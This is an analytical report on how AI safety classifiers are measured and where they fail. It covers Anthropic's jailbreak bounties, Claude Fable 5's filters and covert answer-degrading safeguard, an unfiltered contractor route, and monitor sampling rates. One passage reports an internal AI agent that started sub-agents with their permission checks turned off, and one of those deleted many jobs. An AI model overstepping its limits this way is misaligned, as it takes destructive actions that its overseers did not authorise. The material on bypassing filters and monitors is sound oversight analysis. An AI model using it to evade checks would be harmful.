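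The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which rates are compared. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first rate comes from the 19 extra refusals in a replayed sample and the second from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's newer implementation of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from there to 0.05% is only about 32%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. The conference abstract of the same paper gives the cascade's 0.036% as its main result, which is why two refusal rates circulate for "Constitutional Classifiers++".

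Anthropic's announcement says that the 0.05% applies to "harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused and does not report anyone checking whether the flagged ones were harmful. The difference is negligible if harmful queries are far rarer than flags, but if one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct. The 0.05% is therefore best read as an approximate upper limit on the average false alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no false alarm rates by subject for the final system.

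The red-team results favour the newer designs, though less clearly than the final system's single vulnerability suggests. If the final system and the separate classifiers were equally robust per query, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the newer designs only about 4% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent attempts, although attackers build on what they learn. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between campaigns.

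These counts aren't detection rates. The classifiers may have missed harmful queries beyond the one vulnerability recorded in 198,000 queries, since an attack that answered five of the eight questions wouldn't count. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, after substantial effort.

### Looking for misses after launch

Anthropic used live traffic to measure how often its classifiers flagged exchanges and how much computing they used, but this did not show how many harmful exchanges they missed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company planned to look for misses under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons.

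The main method is offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers reread stored conversations without delaying the user's reply. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the live classifiers miss harmful exchanges and how often they raise false alarms. It has not published either estimate in its ASL-3 reports. Privacy and data-retention rules limit what the offline classifiers can read, and harmful conversations that both sets of classifiers miss are not counted.

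Anthropic's continuing bug bounty supplies attacks devised by outsiders. The company offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and planned to run its offline monitors on the bounty traffic to see whether they flagged the participants who got past the classifiers. This tests the monitors on cases where the answer is already known. The results are a poor guide to how many real users get past the classifiers, because the bounty selects for skill and persistence. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on sale.

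When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate variations of it, then retrain the classifier on them. It tested this on about 16,000 red-team prompts, training on variations of the earlier half and testing on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false alarm rate on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so repairs also need to be tested on harmless expert questions. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected many such adjustments to take one to ten days, and repairs that needed a new design to take weeks or months.

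Faults outside the classifier can also let harmful content through. During the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually an implementation error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that developers must test the whole system from end to end. Anthropic's report says that an outage of the output classifiers in which harmful queries still get answers would be worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. Anthropic expected such outages to be rare but gave no availability figure. The refusal and detection rates exclude traffic that bypasses the classifiers, including traffic from vetted users with exemptions and from the contractors Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months.

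Anthropic's broadest claims about protection are inferences. In its May 2025 report, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how long each jailbreak works and how often a new one appears. If Anthropic took five days to fix each one, a new jailbreak every 50 days would produce the one-in-ten rate, and one every 25 days would produce the one-in-five rate. The company could check its forecast by publishing the dates it learned of and fixed each jailbreak, although any it never discovered would be missing.

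Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the classifiers would hinder someone trying to complete a 50-step scientific process. They assumed that a person using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the classifiers, they assumed a 60% chance of getting full detail, which keeps the chance of success at 95%, and a 40% chance of getting only partial detail, which lowers it to 50%. The average chance of success per step is then 77%. Raising each figure to the 50th power gives a 7.7% chance of completing the process without the classifiers and about a 0.0002% chance with them, a more than 30,000-fold reduction. The median reduction in their simulations was 100,000-fold.

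The result depends on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If the person could try each step twice, with independent chances of success, the rates would become about 88% without the classifiers and 6.6% with them, only a 13-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people can probably recover from some errors.

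## Claude Fable 5: false alarms after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, knowing that its filters would flag many harmless requests. Over the next two months, the company tightened one filter and loosened another. It never published a false alarm rate, but one of its later figures allows a rough estimate for biology.

### Launch with a fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it, and Anthropic notifies the user. Anthropic said it had accepted overly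 broad safeguards to release the model sooner. It deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web and phone apps switch models automatically when a request is flagged. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The same false alarm may give a chat user a slightly worse answer but stop a developer's program. The Decoder reported that rerouted requests also count towards the customer's bill.

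Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Complaints began almost immediately. On 10 June, the question "What is protein?" set off a filter, though it got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complaining that people using AI to study cancer would get no help. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

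### Why "less than 5%" is not a false alarm rate

Anthropic's announcement gives the share of sessions flagged, but not how many of those flags were wrong. Suppose the classifiers flag 40,000 of a million sessions, or 4%. If 1,000 of the flagged sessions were real attempts at misuse, 97.5% of the flags were wrong. If 30,000 were real attempts, perhaps because a few companies were running distillation on a large scale, only 25% were wrong.

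In the earlier chatbot example, the flag rate was a good substitute for the false alarm rate because harmful conversations were extremely rare. It is a less reliable substitute for Fable 5, because it isn't clear which requests count as harmless. If a student asks how cells divide, the question poses no danger, and a flag would ordinarily be considered a false alarm. But Anthropic designed the launch classifier to catch nearly all biology, so the flag is correct by that standard.

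Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both standards. It defines false positives as flags on content outside the classifier's scope, but it also calls the blocked questions of legitimate biology users false positives, although the launch classifier's scope included them. A company that counted only out-of-scope flags could lower its false alarm rate by widening the scope, with no benefit to users. A published rate therefore needs to come with the rule that reviewers used to decide which requests were harmless.

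### From requests to sessions

A session can contain many requests, and one flag is enough to count it as affected. If each request has a probability q of triggering a flag, and a session contains n requests whose flags are independent, then

share of sessions with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of firing on each request, its chance of firing at least once in 50 requests is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Such a classifier could therefore produce a session rate close to the 5% limit Anthropic gave. The rate per request that corresponds to 5% of sessions depends heavily on session length.

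| Requests per session | Flag rate per request that gives 5% of sessions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
| 200 | 0.026% |

Real flags aren't independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. If all sessions had 50 requests, a session rate of 5% would be compatible with any request rate from 0.1% (one flag in each affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions flagged). Anthropic could show where the actual rate falls by publishing the number of flagged requests alongside the number of flagged sessions.

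The unit also affects comparisons with Anthropic's earlier filters. The newer Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, which looks a hundred times lower than 5% of sessions. But if each session had 50 independent queries, that rate would flag about 2.5% of sessions, so the gap could be only twofold. Fable 5's classifiers also cover far more subjects, so a higher rate doesn't mean they are less accurate.

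Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a collection of ten tests. When it tested the successor, Fable 5.1, in September, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't show that flags halved, because the share of tokens also depends on how long the fallback models' answers are.

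### Who the average leaves out

The tests differ widely in how often they set off the classifiers. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback was rare on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from other evaluators, including Vals AI, which runs public and private tests of economically useful work.

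| Test material | Share that Fable 5's safeguards affected |
| --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA, realistic work tasks | 2% of tasks |
| Intelligence Index, ten tests combined | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The 35% figure is uncertain. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam that it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple weighted average, Opus 4.8 took over in only about 15% of tasks.

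Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. Because these are published exam questions, most of the flags were presumably false alarms in the ordinary sense. On the overall Vals Index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

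Benchmarks contain far more graduate science than ordinary traffic does, so none of these percentages is the rate that working biologists experienced. They do show that an average can hide nearly complete blocking in one subject. Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions, and the classifiers flag every one of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

2% × 100% + 98% × 2% ≈ 4%,

which is consistent with Anthropic's statement even though no biologist can get through a session on Fable 5 alone. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes a similar objection on commercial grounds: the few affected sessions may belong to the security researchers and infrastructure builders who most need the model. Flag rates by subject would answer it, as would the share of users who get flagged in most of their sessions.

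### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 initially had another safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction) and making small trained changes to the model's weights.

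*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate, from the original system card, that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman gives the same 0.03%. The similar figure of 0.05% is the share of queries that different filters, the newer Constitutional Classifiers, flagged on an earlier model.

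Even 0.03% of all traffic could be a large share of the requests from the organisations affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and every organisation sent the same amount, the safeguard would alter about 30% of the requests from that 0.1%. If that 0.1% instead sent 1% of all traffic, the safeguard would alter about 3% of their requests. Anthropic did not say how much of the traffic these organisations sent.

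Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard would cause fewer false alarms. With a visible fallback, an attacker can see after every attempt whether the classifier has fired, and can keep rewording a request until it gets through. To withstand this, the developer has to flag a wider range of requests around the forbidden ones, including many harmless ones. If the attacker can't tell which attempts failed, the classifier can be narrower. In a statement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said that this had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

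Critics replied that users can't report errors they can't see. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argued that someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer will blame the difficulty of the problem or their own prompt. mkotlikov also objected that the 0.03% figure doesn't show how many flags were mistakes, and that outsiders couldn't check it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier that visibly downgraded these requests.

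Anthropic's argument about probing is plausible, and the company could estimate its false alarms without relying on complaints. At a flag rate of 0.03%, a million requests would produce about 300 flags, few enough for reviewers to read them all. But reviewers may not know why someone asked a question, and appeals on social media show how useful that context can be. Anthropic also gave no evidence for "very few". Customers can at least count and dispute their own flags when a safeguard is visible, but if it were hidden, they would have to infer when it had acted from patterns in the quality of the answers, and might suspect interference where there was none.

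Anthropic yielded to criticism on 10 June, the day after launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but flagged requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also defended the restriction on national-security grounds, saying that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to improve their chips.

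The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It could have tested its argument by comparing how often the hidden and visible versions flagged harmless requests, but the revised section of the system card omits the 0.03% estimate and gives no figure for the visible version.

Even visible fallbacks are easy to overlook. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A company that relies on user reports to count false alarms will miss some wherever the notice is hard to find.

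### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government placed export controls on both models. The controls required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

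Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a detection rate for one known method, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a method that nobody had yet reported. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of trials. By the rule of three, supporting a rate above 99% would take about 300 independent trials, even if the classifier blocked every attempt.

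Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. A small increase per request could be noticeable in long programming sessions. If the classifier wrongly flagged one additional coding request in 10,000, and errors were independent, about 2% of sessions with 200 requests would have at least one additional false alarm.

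The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This outside judgement is favourable, but it comes through Anthropic and without detection rates. It also doesn't address false alarms or show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards, because the researchers described both versions the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's launch announcement says it made progress towards one in a brief testing period. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours also found no universal jailbreak.

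Anthropic attributed many of the false alarms to a deliberate "safety margin". It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks get only one narrow kind of request past a classifier. With a wide margin, such a jailbreak may let through only harmless requests that the classifier would otherwise have blocked.

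Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how many harmful requests it stops for each harmless one, and Anthropic has published neither number. The company said that the jailbreaks reported so far had reached only the margin or other low-risk behaviour. It found that several less capable models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report, which supports its claim in that case. But a plain count of misses isn't very informative if they differ so much in seriousness. Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their current proposal grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

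### The August revision of the biology safeguards

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. To build the new version, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the exempt, harmless uses in more detail, then asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians could get more help with their work.

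This reduction gives a rough idea of how often the earlier classifier was wrong. Suppose it flagged 1,000 biology requests, and the new classifier flags 150 of the same requests and no others. If the new classifier was right to let the other 850 through, at least 85% of the earlier flags were false alarms by the August rules, so the earlier classifier's precision was at most 15%. But the new classifier may also have let through some requests it should have blocked, since a classifier that had simply become less sensitive could also have produced an 85% drop. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no detection rate for either version.

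The average again doesn't show who benefited. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If 850 of the 1,000 earlier flags came from patients and students and 150 from professional researchers, fallbacks could drop by 85% even if nothing changed for the researchers.

By August, false alarms also disrupted most users less, because flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 on its Intelligence Index and Fable 5 at 62. The fallback might therefore make little difference for general questions, but it still matters for biology, where Opus 5 is less capable, which is partly why Anthropic chose it.

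For professional researchers, Anthropic is relying on its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers verified professionals other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If the researchers who set off the most flags move to that programme, Fable 5's average flag rate will fall even if its classifiers stay the same.

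## Eleven months without filters on Anthropic's contractor traffic

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers blocked nothing on the route to its models used by human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to a model and judge its replies so that Anthropic can train on their judgements. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), its second periodic assessment of catastrophic risk from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the report, puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, an average of roughly 2,660 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate prepared answers.

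Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, so the contractor route had been unprotected from the start.

### How one setting disabled blocking and logging

When a filter raises a flag, the system normally blocks the reply and records the flag so that people or other software can review the conversation. Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the recording. Flagged traffic on the contractor platforms therefore "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report.

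Turning off blocking can be legitimate, because staff who test what a model knows about dangerous biology need its unfiltered answers. If the setting had turned off only blocking, flags from the contractor platforms would still have appeared in the logs, and a reviewer could have seen that the flagged replies had been sent. But the setting also turned off flagging, so the route produced no flags, just as it would have if no contractor had asked a dangerous question.

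The setting also undid the benefit of having several safeguards. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that act during the conversation, slower classifiers that examine it afterwards, and procedures for finding and repairing jailbreaks. Each layer was meant to catch what the others missed. If a live filter misses 5% of harmful conversations and a later review independently misses 20% of those, only 1% escape both, but all of them escape if one setting disables both checks.

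### What Anthropic had claimed in February

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, while its contractor traffic was still unfiltered. It rated the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of any users exempt from them. It had tested the classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming. Anthropic had earlier said that, when vetting, it examined whether an organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and had sound information security.

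The contractors had the same exemption in practice, but outside vendors vetted them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic now writes that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the limited-resource group in the February rating. According to The Next Web, a footnote adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

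In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. These judgements are compatible because the people who used the unguarded route may happen not to have misused it, while the discovery still pointed, Anthropic said, to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". But the ratings are verbal, so outsiders can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

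Outside reviewers had little chance of catching the omission. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, not the one on known chemical and biological weapons. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request an external review of these reports. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust didn't request one for the August report. Even a reviewer of the weapons section would have had to ask for a list of every route to the models, because the description of the classifiers was accurate for the routes they covered.

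### The review of stored conversations

Anthropic later checked for misuse by prompting its Claude Sonnet 5 model to flag harmful biological content in every human turn from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's figures break down as follows.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
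| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though they did find a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Staff read all 62 of the unexplained transcripts, so there is no sampling error for that group. But they read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, by the rule of three nearly 10% of the group, or about 35 transcripts, could still not be. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that an infiltrator would have been in this group, and a person paid to ask dangerous questions has a ready excuse for asking them. At the earlier pace of 200 items a day, one person could have read the other 348 in less than two working days.

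Anthropic based its reassurance partly on most of the conversations being short. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that serious help towards a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But one person can have many short conversations, and the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. Anthropic makes the same point elsewhere in the report, when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because some weapons work looks harmful only across many requests. A better test would group the transcripts by contractor and look for people who kept returning to the same dangerous subject.

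### The limits of using a model as the reviewer

No team of people could have read 133 million exchanges, so using a model was reasonable. The strength of the result depends on the model's detection rate for this material. Suppose ten of the contractors' transcripts had been harmful. If Sonnet 5 detects 90% of such cases, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one of them. If it detects only 20%, there is a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance that it would have flagged none, and the readers would not have seen any of the ten.

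The low number of flags makes this a practical concern. Outside Anthropic's own teams, Sonnet 5 flagged 440 transcripts, about three per million exchanges. Anthropic's newer live classifiers flagged about 500 per million queries in their month of shadow deployment. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and the review counted only cases it graded as high risk. Sonnet 5 may have raised fewer false alarms, but it may also have applied a much stricter standard for flagging and missed more.

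Reading only the human side of a conversation is another weakness, because some exchanges look dangerous only when the request and the reply are read together, as Cunningham and colleagues found with reagents disguised as food flavourings. A disguise that gets past one Claude-based classifier may well get past another. The contractors had less reason than most attackers to use disguises, because no filter was blocking them, though they might still have had to get around the model's own refusals.

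Anthropic could have measured Sonnet 5's performance using the red-teamers' biology conversations, since red-teamers had been instructed to seek harmful answers. Specialists could have decided which conversations contained real harm, and the company could then have counted how many of those Sonnet 5 flagged. The detection rate would probably have been somewhat too high, because conversations from contractors who weren't red-teaming may have been subtler.

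### Coverage, availability and the routes people choose

The contractor gap was a failure of coverage, since the filter had never acted on contractor traffic. An outage, by contrast, temporarily lowers availability on routes that normally have a filter.

If harmful requests are spread evenly across routes and over time, the average detection rate of the whole system is

detection rate while running × coverage × availability.

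With a detection rate of 95%, coverage of 98% and availability of 99.9%, this gives

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.93.

The small effect of losing two percentage points of coverage can be misleading, because coverage in the formula should be the share of *harmful* traffic that passes through the classifier, and operators usually know only the share of all traffic. If half of the people with harmful requests find the unscreened route, the average detection rate falls to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.999, or about 47%. For someone who can choose the unscreened route every time, the detection rate is zero.

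In April 2026, after a tip from outside, Anthropic confirmed that workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use the models. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without biological classifiers that could block content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web doesn't suggest that these workers had any interest in weapons, but the case is a reason not to assume that people will use only the access a company gives them.

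An uptime target doesn't address this, because a classifier that never crashed on the routes it served could have shown 100% uptime while the contractor route went unprotected for about 8,000 hours. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, or roughly eight hours over eleven months. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, outages at that rate would let about 3.3 million conversations through unscreened over eleven months, one-fortieth of the number of exchanges on the contractor platforms.

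### Partial coverage inside the company

Coverage can also be partial. Anthropic uses separate monitors to look for dangerous behaviour by its models when its own staff use them. These monitors check conversations afterwards, and for much of the traffic they check only a sample. ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
| --- | --- |
| Replies with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
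| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If each reply is sampled independently at 0.2%, a model would have to produce about 350 harmful replies before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. Sampling at this rate can show how common a frequent behaviour is, but it will usually miss a rare one. It would still have been an improvement on the contractor platforms, because the sample would have contained some 266,000 exchanges and the route would have appeared in the monitoring records. A 0.2% sample of whole transcripts, though, would have included only about one of the 440 that Sonnet 5 later flagged.

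Anthropic neither logged nor monitored some internal use. In one such case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

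### Checks that would have revealed the gap

Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same ones. The useful checks don't require anyone to decide whether a conversation was harmful, which is the main difficulty in measuring detection.

The first step is to list every route by which a request can reach a model, including apps, cloud resellers, staff tools, test systems and contractor platforms. The list should come from the computers that run the model or from billing records, because a list based on the classifier team's own settings will omit routes that nobody connected to the classifier. Each route also needs a named owner. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, describes another filter that failed partly because it lacked one. Anthropic had tried to exclude from its training data a published set of conversations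 in which a model faked good behaviour. But people had copied the files before Anthropic added the marker that its software looked for, other filtering rules were wrongly configured, and teams disagreed about who was responsible. Such conversations got into the training data of several generations of models.

With an inventory, the operator can compare the number of requests the model answered on each route with the number of verdicts the classifier recorded. The contractor platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day and recorded no flags, so a daily comparison would have shown the discrepancy on the first day. The two numbers must come from independent systems, and the comparison has to use verdicts that the system stored and could act on. If the classifier had scored the contractors' requests and the software had then discarded the scores, a count of scoring operations would still have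 matched the number of requests. The yage.ai post suggests that a separate service issue an unalterable receipt for each request before letting the request through, and that the receipt include the version of the settings in force.

Scheduled known-answer tests check the same thing from the outside. A tester logs in as a contractor and sends a request that the classifier should block. A working classifier that detects 95% of such requests would miss three independent tests in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, so three straight misses justify an immediate investigation. The tester's account must have the same settings as every other account on that route, for much the same reason that airport testers shouldn't be recognisable. Red-teamers on the contractor platforms were in effect running such tests, but nobody was checking the results. Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 of their transcripts,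 an average of more than one a day, while the live system had flagged none of them.

An alarm for missing flags takes even less work, since it uses data the operator already has. If a route handles N requests a day and the usual flag rate is r, the expected number of flags is N × r, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−N × r), provided that flags are independent. At 400,000 exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, the operator should expect 200 flags. Even if contractors set off the classifier a hundred times less often, five days without a flag would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 such periods. A small route takes longer to judge. With 1,000 requests a day and the same 0.05% flag rate, the operator would need six days without a flag before the chance fell to 5%.

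Many alarms, however, go off when the number of flags drops. The contractor route would not have set one off, because its count had been zero from the start. The alarm has to compare each route's flags with those from similar traffic elsewhere.

All of these checks depend on records, so logging needs its own setting that stays on when someone turns off blocking. The yage.ai post recommends the same separation. Separate logging uses storage and reduces privacy, and people with legitimate exemptions may not want the company to keep their most sensitive conversations. An operator can reduce both problems by storing only the time, the route and the verdict, which would be enough to reveal a filter that has stopped working but not to investigate misuse afterwards.

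It is uncertain how much such checks would help a company that already believes its monitoring works. Thezvi doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice its models misbehaving, because Anthropic overlooked unintended internet access in its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Routine checks have an advantage over that kind of review because they run whether or not anyone is suspicious.

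### Failing open and failing closed

A 99.9% target allows 43 minutes of outage a month, which in the example service would affect about 300,000 conversations, three of them harmful. Failing open would leave those three unscreened, while failing closed would refuse nearly 300,000 harmless conversations, adding about a fifth to the 1.5 million false alarms the classifier already raises each month.

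Given those numbers, many companies would choose to fail open, at least for minor harms, but the calculation holds only if harmful requests arrive evenly. Attackers who can tell when the filter is down can save their requests for those minutes, and if they can overload the filter, they can cause the outage themselves. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets anyone who can crash the filter shut down the service for everybody. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, it seems better to risk interrupting the service than to let requests through unfiltered.

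Failing closed also makes faults visible. If the contractor platforms had stopped answering whenever the classifier returned no verdict, tens of thousands of people would have been unable to work, and somebody would probably have fixed the connection within hours. Users don't complain when a filter fails open, because they still get the answers they asked for.

The usual form of failing closed would still not have been enough here, because the classifier hadn't crashed. The system was set to run without it. To prevent this, the computers that run the model would have to refuse any request that arrives without a recorded verdict, and treat "exempt" as a verdict. The records would then have shown an exemption for each of the 50,000 exempt contractors, with a name, a reason and an expiry date.

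As a middle course, the service could pass requests to a less capable model during an outage, similar to how Claude Fable 5 handles flags. Users would still get answers, but this is safe only if the weaker model doesn't need the filter.

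## Experiments on detecting a classifier's decline without labelled data

Known-answer tests and audited samples can show that a classifier has started to miss more harm, but both take time and labour. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of decline in figures that a running classifier produces anyway, such as its scores. Three papers from 2026 tested this approach on filters for harmful text. The alarms usually went off when a large share of the traffic changed, but performed poorly in the one test that used inputs that had fooled the classifier.

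### Why a decline produces no error message

Software can detect a missing verdict, but a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Nothing reveals the fall until someone supplies correct verdicts for comparison, which nobody does for most conversations. A periodic evaluation may find it only after days or weeks.

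A classifier's performance may decline even if the classifier is unchanged. When users adopt new slang, switch languages or copy a new jailbreak, the classifier has to judge text unlike the examples it learned from. Researchers call this change in traffic "drift". Sandoval and Topcu (2026) warn in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that drift can occur without showing up in the block rate, as in the earlier chatbot example.

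### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm compares recent traffic with a reference period. Leong's version compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maximum over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |,

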